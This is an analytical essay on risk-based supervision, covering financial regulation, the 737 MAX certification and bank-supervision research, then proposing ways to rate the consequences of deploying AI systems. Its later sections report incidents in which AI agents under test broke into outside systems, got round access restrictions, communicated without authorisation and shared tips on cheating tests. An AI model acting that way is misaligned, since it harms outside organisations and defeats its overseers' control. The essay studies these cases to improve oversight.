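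Gloster recommended that staff look at a firm's business as a whole, learn to spot signs of fraud in its accounts, and keep all information about the firm in one system that generates automatic alerts. The FCA accepted all nine of her recommendations to it, according to the FCA's *Independent investigation London Capital Finance*. These measures would require training and better software, but probably far less staff time than regular visits to every small firm.

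### How small harms add up

LCF was much larger than its class implied, but small firms can also do great harm together even when a regulator has measured each one correctly. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012) examines how environmental regulators in the UK and Ireland handle low risks. In one of its examples, a farmer who cleans out a milking parlour may put only a little effluent into a river, but if thousands do it, the river may not be able to absorb it all. A regulator would record thousands of low risks if it scored each farm separately, but a serious risk if it scored the practice as a whole.

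Suppose a country has 9,000 low-impact financial firms, about as many as Ireland had under PRISM. Each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and a failure costs €500,000. The country can expect 90 failures a year, costing €45 million. A large bank that has the same chance of failing, and whose failure would cost €2 billion, has an expected loss of only €20 million a year.

The €45 million average can also hide the risk of a much larger loss in a single year. If the firms fail independently, about 90 will fail in most years. But if all 9,000 rely on the same software, and each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in it makes them all fail, the average loss is still €45 million, while the loss in a bad year is €4.5 billion. A supervisor who looks at one firm at a time can't tell these cases apart.

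Regulators can safely give some low risks very little attention. Black and Baldwin separate activities that could never do much harm from those that are low risk only because someone manages them well. They also ask whether a risk is likely to change or accumulate before the regulator next reviews it. A firm that is safe only because it is well managed needs more checking than one that would be harmless even if badly run, since managers leave or become complacent. Yet all the regulators Black and Baldwin surveyed intervened less when they saw evidence of good management.

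Two common remedies for neglecting small firms are random inspections and themed reviews, in which inspectors examine one issue across many firms. Random inspections need little preparation, treat firms fairly and can deter misconduct if the regulator publicises them, but they are much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If 1% of the FCA's 50,000 credit firms had shared a dangerous practice, 300 random visits would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those firms (1 − 0.99^300), but only a 0.6% chance of including LCF. Listening to the people who rang up was a much better way to find a firm like LCF.

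Themed reviews are better suited to a risk that many firms share, but they can lead inspectors to neglect other dangers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive started organising inspections by topic in 2002. Black and Baldwin report that inspectors then felt unable to use their judgment about other dangers they saw on a visit. The agency also had so few inspectors that it visited each firm once every 14.5 years on average.

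Regulators can save time by relying on inspections that others already carry out. England's Environment Agency cut its visits to some pig and poultry farms from two a year to one every three years, because commercial assurance companies were already inspecting those farms annually for supermarkets. Officials said the scheme was working well, though it had only just started. The agency did not use a farm's size to decide whether it could join, reasoning that strong management might make a large farm low risk. This means that farms where an accident could do the most damage can receive less scrutiny because their managers are well regarded.

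### The 737 MAX and a hazard rating from the manufacturer

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft after Boeing did much of the assessment itself.

Aircraft engineers rate how severe the effects of each possible failure would be, and the rating determines how rigorously they must design and check the system, much as an impact class would. The FAA's *Stabilizer Trim System* (2022) contains a safety analysis with Boeing's ratings for the relevant part of the aircraft. The same analysis set out to show that the design complied with the rules. So the company seeking approval also supplied the severity ratings that determined how much checking was required.

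That judgment rested partly on Boeing's assumption that a pilot who felt heavy forces on the controls would immediately correct them. On earlier Boeing aircraft, pulling back on the control column was enough to stop the tail's stabiliser from moving on its own. During an MCAS malfunction, the pilot also had to use a separate electric control within the same three seconds. The Satcom Guru aviation blog post *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) argued that Boeing should therefore have raised the malfunction's rating to "hazardous". That was an outsider's opinion, but the crews in the two crashes did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

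The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators that examined the certification, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as the design of MCAS changed. Boeing had also reused assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking thoroughly enough that they still applied. It described MCAS in scattered documents and never assessed it as one complete function, which made it hard to tell whether the system met the rules.

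The FAA was badly placed to notice because it had delegated a high proportion of the approvals to Boeing employees, some of whom reportedly worked under undue pressure. It also had too few specialists of its own, and some of them knew little about important technical features of the aircraft. The panel concluded that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

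The Transportation Department inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Under that process, the FAA relied on the manufacturer to say which changes from earlier models were significant. Boeing did not list MCAS among them, so the FAA did not focus on it, according to a passage from the inspector general quoted in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. SVB's supervisors could read the bank's size from its accounts, but the FAA could not have learned how dangerous MCAS was without studying it, and Boeing's list gave it no reason to do so.

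One remedy is to have someone other than the applicant decide the class, much as the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case judged the stakes for themselves. But an independent judge needs experts who understand the design, and the designers usually know it best. The 737 MAX panel thought delegation, which is common around the world, could be safe if the FAA was properly involved, and did not recommend ending the practice. It called for more experienced FAA staff, earlier involvement in each project, and procedures to ensure the FAA learned about every design change and the assumptions behind it. It also wanted manufacturers to have safety teams independent of their designers.

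All this would take more staff and could slow down approvals. A less demanding version would let the applicant propose a rating but have the regulator check the assumptions that keep it low, and check them again whenever the design changes. For MCAS, that would have meant testing whether ordinary pilots reacted within three seconds.

Regulators have their own reasons to get a rating wrong. Each division of an agency tends to argue that its own work is high risk because that attracts resources, according to an interview in The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*. Black and Baldwin also describe the opposite temptation, to rate only as many things high risk as the agency has staff to handle. The FAA's Boeing office was so understaffed that it might have been tempted to rate MCAS low even if it had made the decision itself.

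## Whether closer supervision reduces risk

Choosing which firms to examine most closely matters only if close examination makes them safer. Economists have studied whether it does by comparing many banks, mostly in the United States, that received more or less attention, because inquiries into failed banks can't show this.

Simply comparing banks that get more supervision with those that get less is misleading, because supervisors spend more time on troubled banks, so heavily supervised banks tend to have more bad loans. Manela (2018), discussing one study of bank supervision, warned that a weak economy could also increase risk while reducing supervision. Researchers therefore look for banks that got more or less attention for reasons unrelated to their own riskiness.

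### Similar banks in different districts

The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, through 12 regional Reserve Banks. The district boundaries date from 1913, so a company that is among the largest in one district might not stand out in another. In 2014 the largest company in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion.

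Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that each Reserve Bank concentrates on the largest banks in its district. The top five or so in each district got more than twice as many supervisory hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict. They matched each of these banks with two similar ones that ranked lower by size in other districts, and compared their results from 1991 to 2014.

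The top-ranked banks had 15–25% fewer bad loans as a share of lending, and their earnings fluctuated less. The gap was widest when the whole industry was doing badly. The top-ranked banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours are associated with 9–10% less volatile earnings. A bank without the extra supervision would need extra capital equal to about 1.5–2% of its assets to be as far from default.

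The result for earnings is more robust than the result for average bad loans, where the difference was only weakly significant and lost significance when the researchers controlled for conditions in each district. Because a bank's rank isn't random, the leading bank in a region may also have more loyal customers or better managers, although the results were similar when the researchers also matched banks on recent profits and market value.

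The study provides little evidence about the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Giants such as JPMorgan Chase have no lower-ranked equivalent in another district, so the comparison excluded them. The largest top-ranked bank it included had just under $100 billion in assets. Failures were also too rare to use as a measure, so the researchers relied on bad loans and earnings.

### The supervisors who would not move to Dallas

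In 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock moved to Dallas, officially for better transport links. It supervised savings and loan associations, which mainly made mortgages, in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that only two field supervisors remained to watch almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

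During that time, the affected institutions increased their risky property investments by about seven percentage points of assets compared with similar institutions elsewhere. They also grew faster and used accounting gimmicks to inflate their reported capital. More of them later failed, and their failures cost taxpayers more, partly because insolvent institutions stayed open longer.

In 1986 the system's chairman brought in 250 staff from other districts for an intensive six-week effort, according to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche. The additional risk-taking then stopped, they wrote in an early version of their paper. That reversal makes it more likely that a lack of supervisors had caused the risk-taking. Commercial banks in the same region had a different supervisor and showed none of these patterns, which also supports that explanation.

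This is strong evidence that leaving such an industry almost unsupervised is dangerous, particularly since laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had just allowed savings and loans to enter unfamiliar kinds of lending. It is much weaker evidence about what a reasonably staffed agency would gain by adding a few more people.

The episode offers some evidence about which kind of scrutiny works, but does not settle the question. The system employed separate examiners and supervisors. Examiners checked financial reports for technical breaches and had no authority to question what a loan was worth. Supervisors could judge the quality of loans and managers and press boards to change course. The resignations were among the supervisors, which would suggest that judgement kept risk down and technical checks did not, except that the move also disrupted examinations. These did not return to their earlier number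 until 1986, and Kandrac and Schlusche added "and Examination" to the paper's title when they published it in 2021.

### Moving hours from small banks to large ones

Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, used the Federal Reserve's time records to model how supervisors divide their hours. They estimate that doubling the hours spent on a bank lowers its chance of failing or getting one of the two worst ratings in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. For banks that already have one of those ratings, the reduction is about eight points.

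To separate cause from effect, they used a bank's rank in its district, the demands that other banks in the district made on the same staff, and a rule that lets supervisors examine some small, healthy banks every two years instead of every year. All three gave similar results. Estimates of what would happen under other staffing arrangements depend more on the model.

After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by roughly half and cut the share of resources devoted to smaller banks by about half. Eisenbach and colleagues find that the shift in attention made large banks safer but raised risk at small banks by more, so the average bank became riskier.

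The average counts every bank equally, so it doesn't show whether putting scrutiny where the consequences are greatest reduces total harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that moving staff lowers the yearly chance of distress by one percentage point at each of 10 large banks and raises it by a tenth of a point at each of 1,000 small ones. On average, 0.9 more banks would be in distress each year, but the move would still reduce total harm if distress at a large bank did more than ten times as much damage as distress at a small one. Eisenbach and colleagues do not say whether the real shift was worthwhile, because that depends on how much weight society gives to each kind of failure.

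They also found that a 10% larger bank needs only about 6% more resources to supervise. Supervisory hours still rose in proportion to bank size, more steeply than under APRA's square-root rule, because supervisors cared much more about distress at large banks.

Supervisors may have paid too little attention to the probability of distress. They spent more than three times as many hours on banks with the two worst ratings as on the safest ones, but the model suggests that even this was too little. Favouring safer banks weakened their response to risk by about 30%. Distress would also have been about 10% lower if the Federal Reserve had entered the crisis with the larger staff it had in 2014.

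Eisenbach (2016) reports in a blog post that when troubled banks needed more attention, supervisors spent less time on small banks but kept their hours at large ones unchanged. Large American banks therefore had something like a protected minimum of supervisory hours, although no rule guaranteed it.

### Stricter examiners and more failures

Later research makes it harder to say what successful supervision looks like. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) studied banks that state and federal examiners take turns examining. Federal examiners tend to be stricter, so the rotation largely determined which banks faced a strict examiner early in the 2008 crisis.

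Those banks were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, a large effect when the overall failure rate was 3.4%. In the United States, officials usually decide when to close a bank, and they closed the strictly supervised ones about a year sooner, so the higher failure rate doesn't mean that strict examiners made sound banks unsafe. These failures cost the deposit insurance fund less. Strict supervision also reduced lending during a recession, an effect Hirtle and colleagues had not found over their longer period.

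Strict examiners also changed the figures banks reported. Banks often revised their accounts just after an examination, and these revisions explain up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital in the five years before they failed. Correia and colleagues also cite an Italian study in which banks reclassified more loans as bad after unexpected inspections. In a revised abstract, they point out that even "hard information" about a bank's capital is partly a product of supervision. If closer scrutiny generally makes banks disclose more of their bad loans, Hirtle and colleagues may have understated how much it improved the loans themselves.

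Bank examiners seem to learn a modest amount that outsiders could not. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the ratings from 25,245 examinations using financial and market data and each bank's earlier ratings. These data explained 70–80% of the variation. The unexplained share helped predict how banks later behaved, so it was not just noise. That share probably understates what examiners contribute, because they also produced the earlier ratings.

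On-site examinations moved ratings further from the prediction, but by only 0.027 of a grade on average. Nearly all of that difference came from privately held banks, about which the public knows less. A bank's rating also depended partly on who examined it and when. Some examiners were persistently tougher than others, and examiners as a group were most lenient during the financial crisis, toughest in 2014, and lenient again before the failures of 2023.

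### What the Federal Reserve wants examiners to look at

Most of these studies measure how much supervision banks got or how strict it was, not what supervisors spent their time on. Hirtle and colleagues counted supervisors' hours and say they cannot identify which activities reduced risk. The Federal Reserve has since changed what it wants examiners to look at.

*Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025), a memo dated 29 October and released on 18 November, gives examiners new instructions to put a bank's material financial risks first. They should not give excessive attention to "processes, procedures, and documentation" that pose no material risk. Ratings for management and risk management should no longer count for more than other ratings, and reviews comparing several large banks need a senior official's approval. The memo still directs more resources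 to larger, more complex and more systemically important banks, so consequence remains a basis for how much scrutiny a bank gets.

*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced the memo on 21 April and set a formal test for binding findings on safety and soundness. Examiners may now issue one only if the problem has already done significant harm to the bank's finances or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if left unfixed. A loss that would leave the bank less than well capitalised clearly counts. Examiners can raise smaller problems as non-binding observations, and will normally do the same for a serious problem that the bank finds itself and promptly starts to fix.

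*Fed releases new principles for bank supervision* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the principles were meant to sharpen supervision, not narrow it. The American Bankers Association, which publishes the journal and represents banks, welcomed the change. Silicon Valley Bank is a good example for supporters, because examiners' findings there barely addressed the interest-rate risk that contributed to its failure. Vague criticisms of paperwork also cost banks money, and the principles require examiners to state plainly what is wrong and what would fix it.

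The case against the change is that a badly run bank can look healthy for years. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, notes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that an inspector can measure a factory's pollution, but nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure. Loans made without proper checks may perform well until a recession, so an examiner can often see the carelessness long before any losses. He expects supervision to fail when an agency's leaders favour a light touch, cut staff, or stop supervisors from dealing with such latent problems.

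One of his examples concerns credit lines, which are promises to lend on request. International rules once required no capital against lines of up to a year, so banks issued many that lasted just under a year. They complied with the rule while taking more risk than regulators had assumed. Supervisors working inside the banks could see this extra risk, which was hidden from outsiders.

The April test could make it harder to act on this kind of evidence. An examiner who finds loan officers skipping checks in a good year has to show that significant harm is significantly likely, even though none of the loans has gone bad yet. The test allows plausible estimates, and under the memo staff should identify serious threats as early as possible, so a confident examiner could still act. But the memo also encourages banks to report examiners who break the principles, which may discourage examiners from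 issuing findings in doubtful cases.

Tarullo would not restore the old approach unchanged. He thinks supervisors should not dictate how banks design their governance, and that supervision is prone to serious failures even under leaders who believe in it. When agencies try to direct examiners' work, they can discourage the judgement that makes supervision useful.

Nobody yet knows how the new principles will affect bank failures. Tarullo cites reports that the Federal Reserve is also cutting its supervisory staff by 30%, so if banks become riskier, researchers may have trouble telling whether the cause was less scrutiny or a change in what supervisors examine.

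### Reading a policy and checking whether anyone follows it

The Federal Reserve's phrase covers both processes, which are what people at a bank do, and documentation, which is what they have written about it. Suppose a bank's policy says that a second officer must verify the borrower's income on every large loan. An examiner can ask for clearer wording, which improves the document. To find out what officers do in practice, the examiner can pull 50 loan files and ask them what they checked. If officers skipped the check on 5% of loans, a random sample of 50 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one of those loans (1 − 0.95^50).

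Distrusting polished documents is a reason to do more of this second kind of work. The FSA relied too much on a favourable report about risk management at HBOS, but it would have learned even less in 2004 by looking only at loan losses, because the economy was booming.

By this standard, one of the new American principles is a step in the wrong direction. When a bank says it has fixed a problem, examiners should generally rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm it instead of repeating the check. Under the October memo, examiners could rely on the auditors whenever they had rated internal audit satisfactory. The April version is more careful, because examiners must first assess the auditors' work on that fix, but they still aren't allowed to wait to see whether the fix lasts.

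Some documents deserve close attention, especially those an examiner can compare with records. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* examined the effects of a reduction in American supervisors' off-site checking of banks' financial filings. The affected banks lost value and showed signs of manipulating their earnings. The losses were larger at banks whose cash flows were harder for outsiders to understand.

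### What could carry over to AI

The same distinction applies to AI developers.

| What a reviewer examines | At a bank | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The lending policy | The safety policy and safety case |
| Practice | Whether officers verified incomes in a sample of loans | Whether staff ran the promised tests, and what they did when a model failed one |
| Results | Loan losses | Incidents, and how the model does in outside tests |

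Practice may matter more in AI because results are scarce. A bank's losses eventually appear in its accounts, but AI has no long record of failures and no agreed measure of safety. An AI supervisor who waited for evidence of significant harm might have nothing to act on until a serious accident occurred.

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that firms take more risk when they are barely supervised, particularly in a new line of business. Part of the reason is specific to banking, since insured depositors have little cause to worry about what their bank does. But much of the harm from an AI failure would also fall on people outside the company, so developers have a similar incentive to take too much risk. Any agency with a fixed staff faces the trade-off that Eisenbach and colleagues describe. If it moves reviewers to the most consequential systems, it should expect more problems with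 the rest and check that the move is worthwhile.

AI supervisors should also be careful about judging their work by the number of reported incidents. Closer scrutiny made banks admit to more losses and led officials to close more banks, and it could uncover more incidents at AI companies. Beyhaghi and colleagues' results suggest that inside access is most useful where the public knows least, as is the case with many AI developers, although the effect in banking was small.

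Theory gives a reason to expect some evasion of closer supervision. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) describes a bank that can build several risk models and choose which to show its regulator. Monitoring lets the regulator find the others, but the bank responds by producing less information. An AI developer might likewise avoid running a test if it would have to hand over the results. Reviewers could then run the test themselves or require the developer to run it. Leitner and Yilmaz still find heavy monitoring worthwhile when a bank gains either a great deal or very little from the information.

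The effect sizes do not carry over to AI developers. Nobody can say that spending 20% more time supervising a developer would make its models 10% safer, because AI safety has no measure comparable to earnings volatility. There are also too few developers to measure the effect reliably. Suppose ten companies each have a 5% chance of a serious incident every year, and close supervision of five of them halves their risk. After five years, there is a 28% chance that the five less-supervised companies have had no incidents (0.95^25), in which case the supervision would appear to have achieved nothing.

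Reviewers could learn more from smaller and more frequent outcomes, such as how many serious flaws a second team finds after the first has finished. They could also give some randomly chosen model versions a longer review and compare the results with those of similar versions that got the usual review. The comparison would show whether the extra time uncovered more flaws, but not whether developers fixed them or whether the fixes prevented harm.

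## What counts as the consequence of deploying an AI system

An agency that wants to give its longest reviews to the most consequential AI systems can judge each system by the damage its failure could do, leaving aside how likely the failure is. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, judges a bank's global importance this way. It compares this approach to "loss-given-default", the share of a loan that a lender loses once the borrower has stopped paying. Bank supervisors can identify the most consequential banks more easily, because a bank's accounts show its size.

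### Five parts of consequence

The consequence of a deployment is the greatest harm that could credibly follow from one failure or one campaign of misuse. It depends on what the system can do, where and how people use it, how many people and institutions rely on it, what it can act on without approval, and whether anyone could undo the harm or withdraw the system.

Capability means what the system can do when a skilled person gets the most out of it, which may be well beyond what ordinary users see. It is a property of the model, but the other parts of consequence depend mostly on the deployment, so one model may need several ratings.

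The setting includes the tasks people give the system. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up in messages AI agents left for each other during the incident. Agents that can't solve a task within the rules are apparently more likely to break them.

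The people who depend on a system include those who never chose it, such as patients whose hospital uses it. Approval limits a system only if the person giving it has time to understand each request and can refuse, so someone who clicks "yes" 400 times a day prevents little.

Withdrawing an AI system and undoing the harm it caused are separate problems. A company can switch off a model on its own servers in minutes, but people who have read a medical record the model leaked will still know what it says.

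For harm that builds up over time, a rough formula is:

harm = damage per hour at each site × number of sites × hours until someone stops it × share that nobody can undo

Take a payments assistant that misdirects $50 an hour at each of 10,000 companies, which can recover three-quarters of the money.

| Time until someone stops it | Money misdirected | Money lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $2 million | $0.5 million |
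| 3 days | $36 million | $9 million |
| 54 days | $648 million | $162 million |

The payments are invented, but 54 days is the actual time from the first unintended internet access in OpenAI's research systems to the day the company began stopping the tests.

The formula is little use for harm that happens all at once. If a model gives someone working instructions for a weapon, switching it off an hour later doesn't take them back. Reviewers should therefore rate the worst credible scenario instead of averaging the five parts. If they weighted each part at 20%, as the Basel Committee does with its five categories of importance, a system with the highest possible score for capability and zero for everything else would get 20 out of 100.

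### Translating the bank indicators

APRA's six indicators for sorting firms into tiers, which Simpkins (2020) listed in full, all have counterparts in AI, but none fits exactly.

| Bank indicator | Counterpart in AI | Where it fails to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Users, tasks completed, accounts the system can reach | A model with no customers can still do damage |
| Interconnectedness | Products built on the model, and outside systems it can act on | No balance sheet lists these links, and a model may find new ones |
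| Substitutability | How quickly users could switch to another model | The replacement may have the same flaw |
| Complexity | How hard it is to trace what the system did and why | Even a simple product may contain a model that nobody fully understands |
| Critical functions | Whether hospitals, payments or power supplies rely on it | Staff may use a general assistant for critical work without its developer knowing |
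| Resolvability | Whether the developer can withdraw it without serious disruption | Nobody can withdraw copies that other people hold |

A more basic mismatch is that the bank indicators mostly measure what happens when a bank stops working, but an AI system may do its worst damage while working properly for someone who misuses it. Reviewers need one estimate of the harm if a faulty system keeps running and another of the harm if someone switches it off.

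Anthropic's experience in June 2026 shows why the second estimate matters. US authorities ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using one of its newest models, and it disabled two models for all customers, according to B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026). One had been on general release for only a few days, so customers can't have relied on it much. If hospitals had relied on it for routine work for two years, switching it off would have been much harder to justify, and a dangerous fault might have lasted longer. Heavy dependence can therefore make both estimates worse.

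### Compute, users and revenue

Training compute, user numbers and revenue are all easier to look up than consequence, which is why rule-makers like them.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, gives a rough idea of capability, and the developer knows it before release. But it doesn't reflect how people will use the model, so it would miss the small systems, such as those for organ transplants, that the 2025 paper on disclosure and evaluation warned about.

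Training compute may also be becoming a worse guide to capability. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning effort. This is computing power used while a model works on a task, so measures of training compute don't include it. The model behind most of the activity was comparable in scale to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents played a smaller part. This was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that models of similar scale can need quite different amounts of scrutiny.

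The number of users gives some indication of how much people depend on an AI system, but it excludes people who are affected without using it. The main model in the breach was for internal research and had no public users, yet Hugging Face's staff and customers were exposed to it without having used it. Ranking systems by number of users would also place one that gives recipes to a million people above one that ten engineers use to run a power grid.

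Accountants check revenue, and it shows which companies can afford to comply with a rule. But a model used only inside the company earns nothing directly, and neither does one that its developer gives away. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 proposal to regulate large developers as whole companies could avoid this problem by covering their unreleased models. Reviewers would still have to decide which of a company's models to examine first, and they couldn't do that from its total revenue.

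These figures are useful for a first sort, since a popular model from a large developer usually deserves a close look. But reviewers might mistake a low figure for proof that a system is harmless. They could avoid this by using other evidence to raise a system's class but never to lower it, as Ireland's central bank did with its impact ratings.

### One model behind thousands of products

If 4,000 small companies each sell 5,000 people a product built on the same model, a reviewer who rates the products one at a time will see 4,000 minor systems. But a model update that breaks 30% of the products on the same day would affect six million people. Shared software created the same danger in finance, where it made thousands of small firms collectively riskier than a large bank.

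Overseers should rate an AI model for the faults shared by the products built on it, and rate each product for the faults it adds. A homework helper and a tool that calculates drug doses might use the same model, but the dosing tool would need close examination even if the model had an excellent record.

To judge the consequences of deploying a model, a reviewer would need reports from both its developer and its customers, because the developer may not know what the customers have built and the customers can't see inside the model. Adding up the users of every product built on the model would overstate the danger, because some companies check the model's output or stay on an older version.

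### Weights that nobody can recall

With an open-weight release, anyone can download the numbers that make up a model and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot switch off those copies, and users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. In the formula, the time until someone stops the harm has no upper limit.

Reviewers should therefore rate an open-weight model by the worst that a competent outsider could do with it. OpenAI tried to estimate this for its open-weight model gpt-oss by retraining it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which it called malicious fine-tuning. This is a much better test than checking whether the original version refuses dangerous requests, but it only shows what one team could achieve at the time. Someone may later find a better way to retrain the same weights.

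Open release also reduces some kinds of harm. Users don't all lose access when one company has an outage or receives a government order, and independent researchers can examine the model without asking permission.

Developers can also argue that a release adds little danger if similar weights are already public. That's reasonable for a single release, but if ten developers in turn each release something slightly more capable than the last, each can make this argument even though the total change may be large. A reviewer could compare each release with what was available a year earlier, instead of with the most recent release.

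### Harm before release

The models that broke into Hugging Face had not been deployed in the usual sense. OpenAI was testing them and never meant to release the main one. The models also got into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. The agents' unauthorised communication had begun in May during training, before this test.

The breach prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The review, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. One incident exposed several hundred rows of a working database, and another affected 15 outside computer systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. It had by then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing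 else as severe.

A rating that began on release day would have missed all of this. Consequence ratings should therefore count as deployment any run of a model, including in tests and training, that could affect people other than those running it.

The damage in these cases seems to have been modest. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, some involving US government websites, and called their real-world impact minimal. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests, which was a nuisance but not a catastrophe. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by an independent evaluator, grades incidents by how far an agent overstepped its task and how much it deceived people. An agent could get a bad grade for lying about a trivial spreadsheet,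 so the grades reflect how agents behaved more than how much harm they did.

These incidents show how long a problem can go unnoticed. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected the intrusion, and the fourth incident, from January, was not discovered until August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since built software that blocks suspected escape attempts during tests, ends the task and alerts a person. If the software works, it should reduce the delay considerably. METR warns that companies may have failed to notice or report much worse cases.

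### A model that only its developer uses

Some models are used only inside the company that made them. Staff use them to write code and run experiments, often to build the next model. Such a model may have a few hundred users and no revenue, and the company can usually switch it off quickly, so it looks unimportant by those measures.

The consequence of a deployment depends mostly on what the model can reach. A model that suggests code to 20 researchers can do limited damage if they read the code. One that starts training runs by itself and can edit the company's security software might do a great deal of damage, including to people outside the company. Switching the model off may not undo the harm. If a flawed model wrote part of its successor's training data, the successor could have the same flaw. So a developer who describes a use only as "internal deployment", as Google DeepMind did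 in its safety case, has not given a reviewer enough information to rate it.

Internal use can be a reasonable precaution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a limited internal trial of a model built for long tasks. The trial revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed, so the company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It was better to find those failures with a small group of employees than with millions of customers. But the employees were using the model before anyone had tests that could detect its failures, which is a reason to examine internal use earlier rather than exempt it.

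### Harms that nobody has seen yet

Much of the worry about internal models concerns something that has never happened, such as AI systems helping to build successors that people can't control. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that Anthropic's chief executive is among those who fear the Hugging Face breach was just the beginning of AI agents taking over the internet. They add that many security experts have pointed out that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. An OpenAI researcher told them he blamed both weak controls and unexpectedly fast progress.

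Extreme harms are hard to rate under any system. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths, about 23 times the toll of the two 737 MAX crashes. At one in a billion, the figure is eight deaths. There is no record of past cases to show which probability is right, so whoever chooses it also determines the ranking. Sceptics can fairly object that rating such harms would take reviewers away from harms that are already happening. People who are more worried can reply that a rating limited to harms with a track record omits the worst outcomes until one of them occurs.

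Capping the consequence scale removes part of the disagreement. DeepMind's outside reviewers used a threshold for severe harm of about $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. If the top class starts there, nobody has to decide whether the worst case is 5,000 deaths or the end of humanity, because both get the same class.

People would still disagree about which scenarios are credible. Reviewers could ask for a written explanation of how the system's tested abilities and actual access could lead to the harm, and what result would rule that out. A sceptic may say that a clever writer could produce such an explanation for every advanced model, putting too many systems in the top class for it to be useful. Reviewers could also miss scenarios that nobody has thought of. Anthropic, for example, admits it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no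 intended solution within its scope.

On balance, a credible route to harm should be enough to justify a close review, even when the harm is speculative. If the worry turns out to be mistaken, the review will have taken some reviewers' time and perhaps a $1 million audit. Banning a product on the same evidence would be much harder to defend.

### Before or after safeguards

Reviewers must also decide whether to rate a system with or without its safeguards. Suppose an assistant could misdirect $2 billion through many small payments. Its developer says a safeguard stops 99% of them, which would reduce the loss to $20 million and might put the assistant in a lower class.

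If reviewers accept the 99% figure for the safeguard, the developer's documents determine how closely they look at the system, much as Boeing's ratings did for the 737 MAX. If they ignore the safeguard, they rate a product that nobody is selling, and a developer who spent heavily on protection gets the same class as one who spent nothing.

To decide whether a safeguard affects probability or consequence, it helps to ask what it would do once something had gone wrong. Training a model to be honest may make a failure less likely but does little to limit the damage if one happens, so it belongs in the estimate of probability. A $10,000 daily limit on payments reduces the loss whatever caused the failure, so it could reasonably count towards consequence.

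Limits can also fail. Anthropic's models were supposed to have no internet access during the tests, and both the company and its testing partner believed they had none. A safety document describing the arrangement would have been honest but wrong. OpenAI did restrict its models' access, but the models found ways around the restrictions. The company rebuilt part of the system in July, and the agents had regained internet access by 8 July.

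A third option is to count only the limits that an outsider has tested. If 30 independent attempts to get a bad payment past the safeguard all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that it lets through no more than about 9.5% of such attempts (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). After 300 failed attempts, that upper limit is about 1%.

| Rule | Loss used to set the class | Effect of a more persuasive file | Effect of a better safeguard |
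|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore safeguards | $2 billion | None | None |
| Accept the developer's description | $20 million | May lower the class | May lower the class |
| Count only tested limits | About $190 million after 30 attempts; $20 million after 300 | None | May lower the class after testing |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the attempts resemble real ones. An attacker who finds a trick that works will keep using it. Involving an outside organization doesn't guarantee that testing will avoid incidents either. The same outside partner built all the tests in which Anthropic's four incidents occurred, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing of a Claude model.

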